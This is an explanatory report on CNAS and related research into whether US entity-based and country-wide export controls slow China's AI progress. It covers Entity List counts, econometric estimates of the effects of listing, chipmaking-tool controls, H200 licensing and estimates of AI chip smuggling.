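# CNAS research on whether entity-based export controls slow Chinese AI

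## What the Entity List is and how CNAS has counted its growth

The Entity List is a US government list of foreign companies, research institutes, public bodies and individuals. Exporters need a licence to send them specified goods, software or technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these export controls, first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. Its purpose later widened greatly, and from about 2018 the list became one of Washington's main instruments against Chinese technology companies, including the telecoms firm Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

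An entity-based control is an export restriction that applies only to named buyers. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have studied in several ways whether such controls slow China's progress in artificial intelligence. The Entity List is only one layer of the US export control system. The main US ban on selling advanced AI chips to China has applied to every buyer in the country since October 2022 and is not an Entity List measure.

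CNAS takes no institutional positions, so its findings are those of the people who wrote them. Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official, directs the Energy, Economics and Security Program, whose staff count listings on the Entity List. Tim Fist, of the Technology and National Security Program, studies chips. He wrote CNAS's 2025 paper on chip smuggling with Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a separate think tank.

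### What a listing does

Each entry on the list gives a licence requirement, which states the goods that need a licence, and a licence review policy, which states how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will judge an application. Both add to the ordinary rules. The guide in BIS's *Entity List* gives the example of an item classed as "EAR99", the residual category for goods too ordinary to appear on the main control list. Exporters can often ship such an item without a licence, but they need one if the buyer's entry covers all items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the BIS rulebook. The usual exemptions don't apply unless the entry allows them, and BIS denies the application if any policy that applies to the sale requires denial.

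Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, report that the license requirement in practice covers everything subject to the EAR, and that the vast majority of listed Chinese firms face a "presumption of denial". BIS can still approve an application under that policy, but its default is to refuse.

A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments decides who goes on the Entity List. The standard of proof, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". A significant risk that a company will act against US security or foreign policy interests is enough. A company can also be listed without having done anything itself, if its government persistently stops US officials from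 checking where exported goods went.

An ordinary listing covers only items subject to the EAR, which may not include a chip made in Taiwan. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US control to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. BIS applies the rule to a listed company by adding a numbered footnote to the company's entry. A foreign seller, such as a Taiwanese factory supplying a customer in Shenzhen, then needs a US licence if it knows that the item meets the technology test and that the footnoted company is a party to the deal or will receive the item inside something it has ordered.

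The first Trump administration created the company-specific version of the rule for Huawei in 2020. In CNAS's *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2023), Kilcrease and Michael Frazer explained that the footnote in practice cut Huawei off from the global chip supply, because manufacturers make nearly all the world's chips with US tools and software.

### One buyer, one chip

Suppose an AI company in Beijing wants to buy Nvidia's H100, a processor for training and running large AI models. Under an entity-based control, the exporter needs a licence only if the company is on the list. A country-wide control requires a licence whoever the Chinese buyer is. Washington does not want to stop every sale of electronics to China, so a country-wide control must also define the goods it covers. For AI chips, it covers those above a performance threshold.

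The October 2022 rule combined a limit on processing power with one on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) puts the second limit at 600 gigabytes per second and notes that the control applied only to China, with a presumption of denial for most buyers. The rule covered Nvidia's H100 and its predecessor, the A100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with the data link cut to 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 BIS instead based the threshold on a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, roughly performance for a given chip area. The new threshold covered the A800 and H800 too, and Nvidia designed another set of chips, including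 the H20. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) sets out this sequence.

The months between the two rules show how the layers combine. The A800 was then on sale in China, and a buyer's position depended on both the chip and the list:

| Buyer in China, early 2023 | H100 (above the threshold) | A800 (below it) |
|---|---|---|
| Not on the Entity List | Licence needed | No licence for ordinary commercial use |
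| Listed for all items subject to the EAR | Licence needed | Licence needed if shipped from the US |
| Listed, with a Foreign Direct Product footnote | Licence needed | Licence needed even if made abroad with US tools |

Since October 2022, a listing has added little to the restrictions on the best AI chips. It matters for items below the threshold for those restrictions, including second-best chips, ordinary components, software, and some chipmaking tools.

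The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used the two approaches together from the start. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that created the country-wide chip ban, also widened the controls on foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. The chip ban has its own Foreign Direct Product Rule, which depends on where the chip is going. By late 2024 it also covered buyers anywhere whose parent company is headquartered in China, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence even if it was not on the Entity List.

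The ban is neither permanent nor complete, because BIS can grant licences. In August 2025 it approved sales of the H20 in China on condition that the US government receive 15 percent of the proceeds. The controls still apply by country, though. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restored earlier licence requirements for groups of countries that include China, and added five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk of diversion. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

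### The counts

CNAS began publishing *Sanctions by the Numbers* in February 2020 as a tally of US financial sanctions. Kilcrease and Frazer's edition of March 2023 made the Entity List a major part of its coverage of China. Staff read BIS's notice of each addition and record the name, the address and the reason given. An organisation with two stated reasons counts once in the total and once under each reason. Hong Kong and Macau count as China. Subsidiaries count separately, so the Foreign Direct Product action against Huawei and 47 of its subsidiaries appears as 48 cases.

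By the end of 2022, the list held 603 Chinese names. CNAS's *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2024), which reviewed 2023, counted 260 Chinese additions in Donald Trump's first term and 303 under Joe Biden up to the end of 2023. The largest year was 2024, for which *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2025), by Eleanor Hume and Kyle Rutter, counted 263 Chinese additions, slightly more than half of all additions worldwide. The figures for 2025 come from *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026).

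| Period | Chinese additions | All additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 68 (13 percent) | 524 |
| 2023 | about 154 (33 percent) | 467 |
| 2024 | 263 | 520 |
| January 2025 (Biden) | most of the 40 | 40 |
| Rest of 2025 (Trump) | 95 | 143 |

The stated reasons for the additions are more informative than the totals. Of the 263 Chinese entities added in 2024, BIS listed 132 for contributing to China's advanced semiconductor industry and 55 for other military modernisation, including at least 22 in quantum technology and 11 connected with high-altitude balloons. It listed another 59 for supplying Russia's war effort. BIS also applied Foreign Direct Product footnotes to 105 Chinese entities that year, about double the recent average. Of these footnotes, 89 concerned supplies to the Russian and Belarusian military and only 16 concerned Chinese semiconductors, so the increase does not indicate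 a sharp tightening of technology controls on China.

CNAS gives China a 33 percent share of the 467 additions in 2023, or about 154, but elsewhere in the same edition counts 78 "China-related" additions. The first figure is probably based on the entities' addresses and the second on the reasons they were listed. The edition also reports that 60 entities in China were listed for helping Russia evade controls, and that most of the 29 listings over Pakistan's missile and nuclear programmes were of firms in China. Together these account for nearly all of the gap. If this explanation is right, roughly half of the Chinese entities added in 2023 were listed for reasons unrelated to China's own technology.

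The pace dropped in 2025. The second Trump administration added 95 Chinese entities, about two-thirds of all its additions. About two-thirds of the 95 were listed for military modernisation, a category in which CNAS includes hypersonic missiles, quantum technology, AI, semiconductors and supercomputing. The administration applied Foreign Direct Product footnotes to only 14 entities of any nationality. It also issued an Affiliates Rule that would have extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but then suspended the rule in a deal with Beijing.

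### Why a count does not measure effect

All the figures so far count US government actions. Each listed firm adds one to the total, whether it is a small trading company in Hong Kong or China's largest memory-chip maker. The count may rise because officials are pressing harder, or because listed firms keep reappearing under new names and officials have to list them again. It may fall because of trade talks, or because country-wide rules make individual listings less necessary. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns against comparing years under different administrations without that background.

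Counts of Chinese additions to the Entity List are somewhat uncertain. Albertson and colleagues, using another government database, count 183 for 2023 and 308 for 2024, well above the CNAS figures for the same list. Differences in how subsidiaries, aliases and multiple addresses are counted could produce a gap of that size.

Kilcrease and Frazer's own examples show that a listing's effect is hard to judge from the listing alone. Huawei fell from second to ninth place among the world's smartphone makers, mainly because it could not get high-end chips. Hikvision, a surveillance-camera company on the list since 2019, seems to have carried on much as before. Kilcrease and Frazer suggest that officials considered harsher sanctions in 2022 because they were frustrated that existing measures had had minimal impact. Huawei was subject to the Foreign Direct Product footnote, which may explain part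 of the difference, but two cases are not enough to settle that.

Measuring a listing's effect requires an estimate of what would have happened to the same firms without it. Albertson and colleagues, economists at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works mainly for the US government, attempted such an estimate. They searched Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts, for data from 2012 to 2024 on 1,227 listed firms with Chinese addresses. They found some financial data for 660 firms, and enough to analyse for 149. They drew their comparison group from about 115,000 unlisted Chinese firms in the same industries.

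The method is difference-in-differences. For firms listed in year *g*, the quantity of interest in a later year *t* is

ATT(*g*, *t*) = E[*Y*ₜ(1) − *Y*ₜ(0) | listed in *g*],

the average gap between the outcome *Y* with the listing and the outcome without it. Nobody can observe the second term. The economists estimated it from the change, between the year before the listing and year *t*, at firms that BIS had not yet listed, giving more weight to those that resembled the listed firms beforehand. The estimate is sound only if both groups would otherwise have followed parallel paths. Their movements before the listings were similar enough for the economists to accept that assumption.

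Over the five years after listing, firms' revenue was an estimated 58 percent lower on average than it would otherwise have been, total assets 36 percent lower and employment 33 percent lower. The revenue loss grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent in the fifth, although the fifth-year figure is based only on firms listed before 2020. Profit and the standard solvency ratios showed no significant change, so listed firms seem to have shrunk without becoming insolvent. A second method, which matched listed firms to similar ones in their industry, showed revenue falling across industries, and fastest in electronics and computing.

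These results are good evidence that a listing is more than symbolic, but they come from only 149 firms, 12 percent of the total. To be included, a firm needed at least three years of accounts after its listing. Because the data end in 2024, this requirement excludes every firm listed in 2023 or 2024, including all 132 semiconductor listings that CNAS counted for 2024. It also excludes firms that collapsed soon after listing, so the finding about solvency partly reflects how the sample was selected, as the economists acknowledge.

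They also could not see whether a listed firm had moved business to a new, unlisted affiliate. If it had, its own accounts would show a collapse while the wider group lost much less. Sales may also have passed to unlisted Chinese competitors. Because some of those competitors could be in the comparison group, this would enlarge the measured gap even if China as a whole lost little.

Albertson and colleagues measured only financial outcomes. They state that their results don't show whether the list stops US technology from reaching China, and that they did not study controls on particular goods, the kind Washington has mainly used for AI chips. Several other studies they cite found that listed Chinese firms later spent more on research and filed more patents.

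## What company-by-company rules miss, and whether country-wide rules do better

For most of the Entity List's history, US rules let listed firms move business to unlisted affiliates of the kind the MITRE economists could not trace.

### Affiliates of listed firms

BIS used to treat a listed company's subsidiaries, parent and sister companies as "legally distinct" from it. A listing covered the company's branch offices, which were part of the same legal person, but it covered a separately incorporated subsidiary only if BIS had named that subsidiary too. A subsidiary's tie to a listed parent was a warning sign for exporters, and selling to it without a licence was unlawful if the goods were going on to the parent. Otherwise the subsidiary could buy freely. BIS could respond only by naming affiliates one at a time, as it did with dozens of Huawei subsidiaries.

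The Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025, replaced this standard with an ownership test. A company would face the same restrictions as its listed owners if listed parties held at least 50 percent of it, directly or through other companies. The rule adds stakes together, so it would cover a firm owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another. It would not cover a firm in which listed parties held 49 percent, though BIS told exporters to check such customers more carefully.

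The rule had been in force for about six weeks when BIS suspended it for a year, from 10 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, so in December 2026 the old standard still applies. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce. China likewise extended its suspension of trade and investment bans on 11 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). The BIS rule may also change before it returns, because BIS has yet to consider the public comments on it.

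CNAS's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* (2025) appeared after the rule was published and a few weeks before it was suspended. It warned that using export controls as a general trade instrument could create the impression that "national security can be traded away for commercial gain", and urged officials to say which controls were not negotiable. The suspension closely fits this warning, although the warning was about export controls in general.

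The rule had already caused trouble in Europe. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of older types of chips, has a Chinese parent on the Entity List. According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, US pressure connected with the rule helped lead the Dutch government to take back control of the company, and China retaliated.

### Buyers acting for someone else

An ownership test misses front companies that the listed firm doesn't own. Huawei seems to have used one to buy from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips to other firms' designs. TSMC had needed a US licence to make chips for Huawei since 2020. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (Janet Egan and James Sanders, 2026) reports that researchers discovered in late 2024 that Huawei had probably obtained nearly three million TSMC-made chips through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo was not on the Entity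 List at the time, and no public evidence suggests that Huawei owned half of it, so the Affiliates Rule would probably have made no difference.

Fist and Grunewald's 2025 paper on smuggling uses an estimate of how many AI chips Huawei could make from these orders. What TSMC supplied were dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two of them in one package. The estimate assumes that 75 percent of the packages work:

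| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Dies from TSMC | 2,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Pairs of dies | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Working 910C chips, at 75 percent | 750,000 | 1,125,000 |

The estimate is proportional to the packaging rate, so at 60 percent it would be 600,000 to 900,000. It is closer to an upper limit than to a count of finished chips, because it assumes that every die goes into a 910C and that Huawei can find enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor and is scarce in China.

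Even so, the TSMC dies could yield the equivalent of roughly 570,000 to 850,000 Nvidia H200s, based on figures from Egan and Sanders that imply a 910C has about three-quarters of an H200's processing performance. Egan and Sanders expect all of China's own factories to produce the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026.

A country-wide rule does not solve this problem by itself. The chip ban already applied to Sophgo if the chips were above the performance threshold, but a contract manufacturer has to judge from the customer's design what the finished chip will be able to do. BIS addressed this in January 2025 with its Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which presumes that an advanced chip falls under the AI chip controls unless its designer is "approved" or "authorized" or the manufacturer can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule narrows the ways to show otherwise, as Morrison Foerster explains.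 For this kind of order, BIS has in effect reversed the Entity List's approach by naming the designers it trusts.

### Chipmaking tools

China can also make AI chips itself if it has the lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and the Dutch company ASML is its only commercial supplier. In 2019 the first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China, and they have stayed out.

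Deep ultraviolet immersion (DUVi) machines are the previous generation. Chinese chipmakers have learned to make finer circuits with them by multipatterning, which splits a dense pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn. The process is slow and expensive, and many more chips fail, but it can produce AI chips.

US and allied rules ban sales of the most advanced DUVi machines to all of China, but ban sales of less advanced ones only to named entities. Michelle Nie, Autumn Dorsey and Janet Egan argue in CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) that this leaves most Chinese buyers free to purchase machines that can make restricted chips. The named firms can keep using machines they bought before the controls, or obtain more illegally from firms that are still allowed to buy. Dorsey works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank;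 the other two are at CNAS.

Their main figures are for 2024, when ASML sold 70 percent of its DUVi systems to Chinese entities. SMIC and other Chinese firms spent $38 billion with the five largest US and allied toolmakers that year, 66 percent more than in 2022, which implies about $23 billion in the earlier year. Spending rose while the country-wide controls on advanced chipmaking tools that Washington introduced in 2022 were in force, so a country-wide control with a high threshold can evidently leave much trade untouched.

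The figures show that buyers could get the equipment, but not what they made with it. DUVi machines also produce ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and the $38 billion covers every type of chipmaking equipment. Some firms may have bought early because they expected tighter rules.

Nie, Dorsey and Egan want a ban on all DUVi sales to China. They accept that the chips China makes with DUVi are worse than American ones, but argue that China can compensate by using more chips. This takes more electricity, which matters less to China because it is adding energy sources ten times faster than the United States.

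They would also stop ASML from servicing the machines already in China, which a sales ban would not affect. One manufacturing expert told them that ASML must maintain its tools about every six months. They conclude that China's DUVi fleet would degrade significantly within a year without this work, whereas a maintained machine may last for 30 years. One expert's account is thin evidence for such a strong prediction. CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Chinese manufacturers are upgrading old ASML machines to make 7-nanometre chips. If local engineers can do that, they may be able to do some of the maintenance too. ASML was still selling to Chinese customers and servicing their machines in April 2026.

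Nie, Dorsey and Egan would prefer the United States to act with the Netherlands and Japan, and to bring in Germany, which controls key optical systems, and South Korea, which is central to high-bandwidth memory. If the allies refused, BIS could use the Foreign Direct Product Rule to block sales of foreign-made DUVi machines. They call this an extreme measure, useful partly as a threat in negotiations.

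They concede that under a full ban, the Dutch toolmaker ASML and its Japanese counterparts Tokyo Electron and Nikon would lose sales, China would retaliate, and Washington would have to keep up the diplomacy for years. American chip and AI companies, by contrast, would gain from weaker Chinese competition. They argue that the whole alliance benefits from American leadership in AI and that the losses are modest beside the consequences of Chinese superiority, but this might not persuade the Dutch government.

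Critics object that tighter controls push China towards making its own equipment. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) makes this argument against the MATCH Act, a bill to extend chip-industry controls. Nie, Dorsey and Egan reply that China has pursued self-sufficiency for over a decade and will continue whatever the US does. They argue that restrictions would slow this effort because China would have to divide its few high-end lithography engineers between repairing old machines and developing new ones. China reportedly has a prototype EUV machine, but it is not expected to be commercially viable before 2030. SMIC is testing a DUVi machine from Yuliangsheng, a Chinese startup.

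The reply is more convincing about the government's aims than about Chinese chipmakers' incentives. A factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk an unproven domestic machine. A ban would give Yuliangsheng customers who have no other supplier, and their experience would help it improve its machines. The ban could therefore reduce China's chip output for some years while speeding up its toolmaking. Nie, Dorsey and Egan do not estimate either effect.

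### Kilcrease on allies and evidence

Emily Kilcrease has been more cautious about broad controls. In December 2022, she and Sarah Bauerle Danzman published an article in Foreign Affairs whose subtitle said that unilateral attempts to contain China's technology ambitions "will fail". The following month, in CNAS's *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023), she called the October 2022 controls a risky gamble. She accepted that China could not replace American chip designs and tools in the short term. But she argued that in the longer term, foreign firms would have a strong commercial reason to sell China what American firms no longer could, unless their own governments stopped them.

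She gave an example in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, CNAS's *U.S. Economic Security Strategy, Authorities, and Bureaucratic Capacity* (2024). The United States restricted exports of satellite technology to China, but Europe did not adopt similar controls, and European firms helped advance China's satellite programme. American companies lost revenue, with little loss to China.

The comparison with chipmaking is imperfect because Washington can use the Foreign Direct Product Rule to forbid some of the replacement sales that Kilcrease feared. That power lasts only as long as foreign suppliers need American technology, and using it gives them a reason to find alternatives.

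Kilcrease also wanted evidence before Washington went further. She asked Congress to have country-wide controls on commercial technology assessed for how well they would work, how much they would harm American competitiveness and how likely allies were to support them. She also recommended evaluating the Foreign Direct Product Rule separately and studying whether the government could publish more export control data. The Treasury already had an office to assess the economic impact of sanctions, but Kilcrease pointed out that there was no equivalent for export controls.

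The Netherlands and Japan adopted controls on chipmaking tools in 2023. In *Choking on Export Controls?*, Kilcrease (2025) judged their agreement with the United States a political success because the three countries had acted together in peacetime and outside the usual international regimes. But she called it "a single tactical victory". The two allies never matched every American restriction. For example, they did not prohibit their citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories.

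The law is part of the reason. According to CSIS, the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot control items outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international agreement on goods with both civilian and military uses. The 2023 measures suggest that this limit is less absolute than CSIS implies. Kilcrease said in 2024 that most allies have no easy way to impose such controls.

Washington's bargaining with Beijing has not helped. In August 2025 Kilcrease noted that the United States had become more willing to negotiate over export controls, including national security controls, which it traditionally kept out of such talks. Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to Derisk From China* (2025) reports her concern about how this would look to Japan and the Netherlands after years of American requests. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration had promised stronger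 controls on chipmaking equipment and pressure on allies to match them. In June 2026 David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, found that neither had happened yet.

Some historical evidence supports Kilcrease's caution. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws lessons from CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the communist bloc during the Cold War. It predicts that today's technology controls will also weaken over time, and notes that Huawei recovered from the American measures by developing its own technology and widening its product range.

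Kilcrease and the DUVi article both argue that allied controls work better than American ones alone. They differ on how much Washington should know before it extends a ban, and on whether it should be ready to coerce its allies. The EUV ban is the best precedent for a country-wide control on tools, but it involved only one supplier and had the agreement of that supplier's government, two advantages that a DUVi ban would lack.

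### H200 sales and the return to vetting buyers

While these authors debated wider bans, the Trump administration loosened the existing ban on AI chips. In December 2025 the president announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 is a Hopper-generation chip like the H100, but with more memory. On 13 January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) explains. Before export, the chips must go to a laboratory in the United States for testing, which lets the government collect its share as an import tariff.

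Every sale to China still needs a licence. But approval now depends largely on who the buyer is and what the exporter certifies about it, so the policy has much the same weakness as the Entity List.

The rule caps exports of each chip at half the number sold in the United States. Egan and Sanders start from an estimate that Nvidia has sold two million H200s and assume that 85 percent, or 1.7 million, went to American users, so the cap would allow 850,000 exports. AMD's MI325X, the other chip they expect the government to approve, brings the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice their estimate of China's own production in 2026. If the administration licensed every chip that the rule allows, the total would be 2.3 million. Officials can also change the rule or approve sales above the cap.

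Exporters must certify that no military-linked or blacklisted organisation will have access to the chips. Egan and Sanders consider this almost entirely unenforceable. Once the chips are in China, a buyer can pass them to someone else, and the Sophgo case shows how a sanctioned firm can order through another company. They also cite CSET research which found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won more than one AI contract from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. Screening for obviously military buyers would miss most of these organisations.

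Customers can use a chip through the cloud without possessing it. Exporters must get Chinese buyers to describe how they screen their cloud customers. But Egan and Sanders consider it unrealistic to expect a company such as Alibaba to report a customer against the Communist Party's wishes, especially as Chinese law obliges firms to assist the security services. The remote-access rule of November 2026 doesn't solve this, because BIS (2026) presented it as a measure against the use of data centres in third countries, and Alibaba could rent out licensed H200s inside China.

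Another condition is that sales to China must not delay American orders. Egan and Sanders doubt that any exporter could honestly certify this, because the H200 uses the same TSMC production process as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and the 2026 supply of high-bandwidth memory had largely sold out. Later evidence from CNAS (2026) supports them, reporting in May that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier.

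The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, reached a similar verdict in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s: Tough Guidelines, Weak Enforcement* (2026). Case-by-case review also depends on the officials who carry it out. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

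Beijing also limited the trade. Its customs officers reportedly told agents in early 2026 that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. In July Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each company's American licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

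Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the cap. Nvidia then stopped these sales, although it still had US approval, and on 17 November 2026 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave analysts a forecast that included no more of them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who returned as chief executive later that month, was still defending sales to China in early December (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026).

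## Estimates of how many banned AI chips reached China

Chinese buyers were getting banned Nvidia chips through intermediaries years before the US licensed H200 exports to China. Fist, Grunewald and others have been estimating the number since 2023. Their figures are evidence about the country-wide chip ban, not the Entity List.

The figures still matter for entity-based rules because a new front company isn't on any list. In general terms, a company outside China orders the chips and passes them to a Chinese buyer. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, point out that someone can set up a front company within days, while investigators may need years to uncover it. BIS can list the company afterwards, but by then the chips have gone. The country-wide ban had a similar weakness. Until November 2026, an exporter generally needed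 no licence to sell to an ordinary customer in Malaysia or Singapore, so much depended on whether the seller recognised a front company.

### From hundreds of chips to 140,000

In June 2023, *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls*, a Foreign Policy article by Fist and his co-authors, cited reporting that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China. It also cited reports that blacklisted Chinese organizations, including the country's top nuclear weapons laboratory, had gained access to restricted chips by smuggling them or renting them through the cloud.

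Four months later, Fist and Grunewald's own estimate was much lower. In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), they guessed that hundreds of controlled chips would enter China that year, or plausibly the low thousands. The two figures may not conflict, because the earlier one is for chips already in the country and could include A100s that Chinese firms bought lawfully before October 2022.

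Fist and Grunewald also estimated that a concerted smuggling effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, with simulations ranging from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. In the 2025 paper, they restated the forecast as an even chance of more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Earlier in October 2023, Grunewald and Aird (2023) had published a similar forecast in *AI chip smuggling into China*, with a median of 5,500 chips for 2025 and a 95 percent interval from 150 to 200,000. The two closely related forecasts came out in the same month, but their medians differed by a factor of more than two, and the higher one was for the earlier year. Fist and Grunewald said their numbers mainly showed that large-scale smuggling was plausible.

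They also suggested that smuggling would do serious harm if it supplied the thousands or tens of thousands of chips an AI lab then needed to develop a leading model. They therefore wanted to hold smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year.

By June 2025, CNAS researchers believed that a concerted effort to get banned AI chips into China was under way. Their new median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, eleven times their earlier median, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

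### The evidence behind the 2025 estimate

Grunewald and Fist gave four reasons to expect a large number. One was that Chinese traders had moved American technology past export controls before, usually without penalty. China shipped more than $570 million of US chips to Russia in 2022, up from $51 million the year before.

Chinese developers also had an incentive to obtain banned chips. The best banned chip was about seven times as powerful for AI training as the best chip that exporters could legally sell to China, and two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese chip. Of 22 notable models developed only in China with known hardware, developers had trained just two on Chinese chips.

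These two arguments make smuggling likely but are little help in estimating its scale. The paper's evidence of scale comes from journalists and online advertisements. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling. One broker described an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, and another handled a $103 million order. Singapore charged three men over servers worth $390 million. A Chinese start-up founder estimated that the country held more than 100,000 H100s. Reporters also found that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests that they were not very scarce.

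For the advertisements, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and checked each result by hand. They found 132 listings for banned products: 57 for servers, which typically hold eight chips, and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers on one of the sites gave their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. Applied to every listing, those averages give

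57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips,

which matches the paper's figure of around 100,000 for the total stock in December 2024.

That total is unreliable because it applies averages from sellers who stated their stock to many who did not, and it counts the same chips twice if two dealers advertise them. Grunewald and Fist accept that some listings are probably fake or for counterfeit goods. They also think the biggest deals never appear online, which would make the total too low. The listings are good evidence that a market exists, which is mainly how Grunewald and Fist use them.

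### How the model works

Grunewald and Fist estimated the annual figure with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a stated range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is, given those ranges.

CNAS researchers modelled two smuggling pathways. In the first, many shell companies buy small quantities from resellers in third countries. In the second, a few real cloud companies act as fronts, buy in bulk from chip or server makers, and send part of each order to China.

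| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Pathway one: sellers in China | 38 to 150 |
| Pathway one: chips per seller per month | 17 to 1,000 |
| Pathway two: cloud companies acting as fronts | 1 to 10 |
| Pathway two: chips ordered by each per year | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Pathway two: share sent on to China | 40 to 99 percent |

They gave a 75 percent chance that only pathway one was in use in 2024 and a 20 percent chance that both pathways were. The remaining 5 percent or so is the chance that the whole framework is wrong.

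Pathway one therefore produces most of the result, and a reader can roughly reproduce it by hand. If each input follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its median is the square root of the product of the two ends of its range. That gives about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month each:

√(38 × 150) × √(17 × 1,000) × 12 ≈ 118,000 chips a year.

Adding pathway two in a fifth of the runs raises the median towards 140,000.

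The estimate depends heavily on the top of the range for sales per seller. In the press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, the average seller sold about 200 chips a year, or 17 a month. They made this the bottom of the range because single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips suggested that some sellers were much larger. At 200 chips a year each, 75 sellers would sell only 15,000. If the top of the range were 500 a month instead of 1,000, the pathway's median would fall to about 84,000, and the probability that smuggling exceeded 100,000 chips, which the paper considers more likely than not, would be close to 50 percent.

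The number of sellers is also uncertain. It comes from a Wall Street Journal report of about 70 sellers, which agreed with the count from the marketplace search. Its reporters had verified only 25 of the 70, fewer than the lowest number in the modelled range, though the unconfirmed sellers may well have been genuine.

The model takes its inputs from the press reports and the listings, so it does not independently confirm either. The start-up founder's guess, the stock implied by the listings and the model's median are all near 100,000, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent estimates would be. Grunewald and Fist describe their result as an extrapolation from known cases. They also expect that they underestimated the difficulties of smuggling, because they concentrated on how it could succeed. The paper overstates its result in one place, where it says the evidence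 "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips, since the simulation supports only "more likely than not".

### How much computing power this gave China

Grunewald and Fist compared the smuggled chips with the other AI chips China acquired in 2024, which were Huawei's Ascend chips and about a million legally sold Nvidia H20s. SMIC made some of the Ascend chips, and others used the TSMC dies that Huawei had obtained.

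| Use | Smuggled share of compute acquired in 2024, median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training models | 10 percent | 1 to 40 percent |
| Running models (inference) | 6 percent | 1 to 30 percent |

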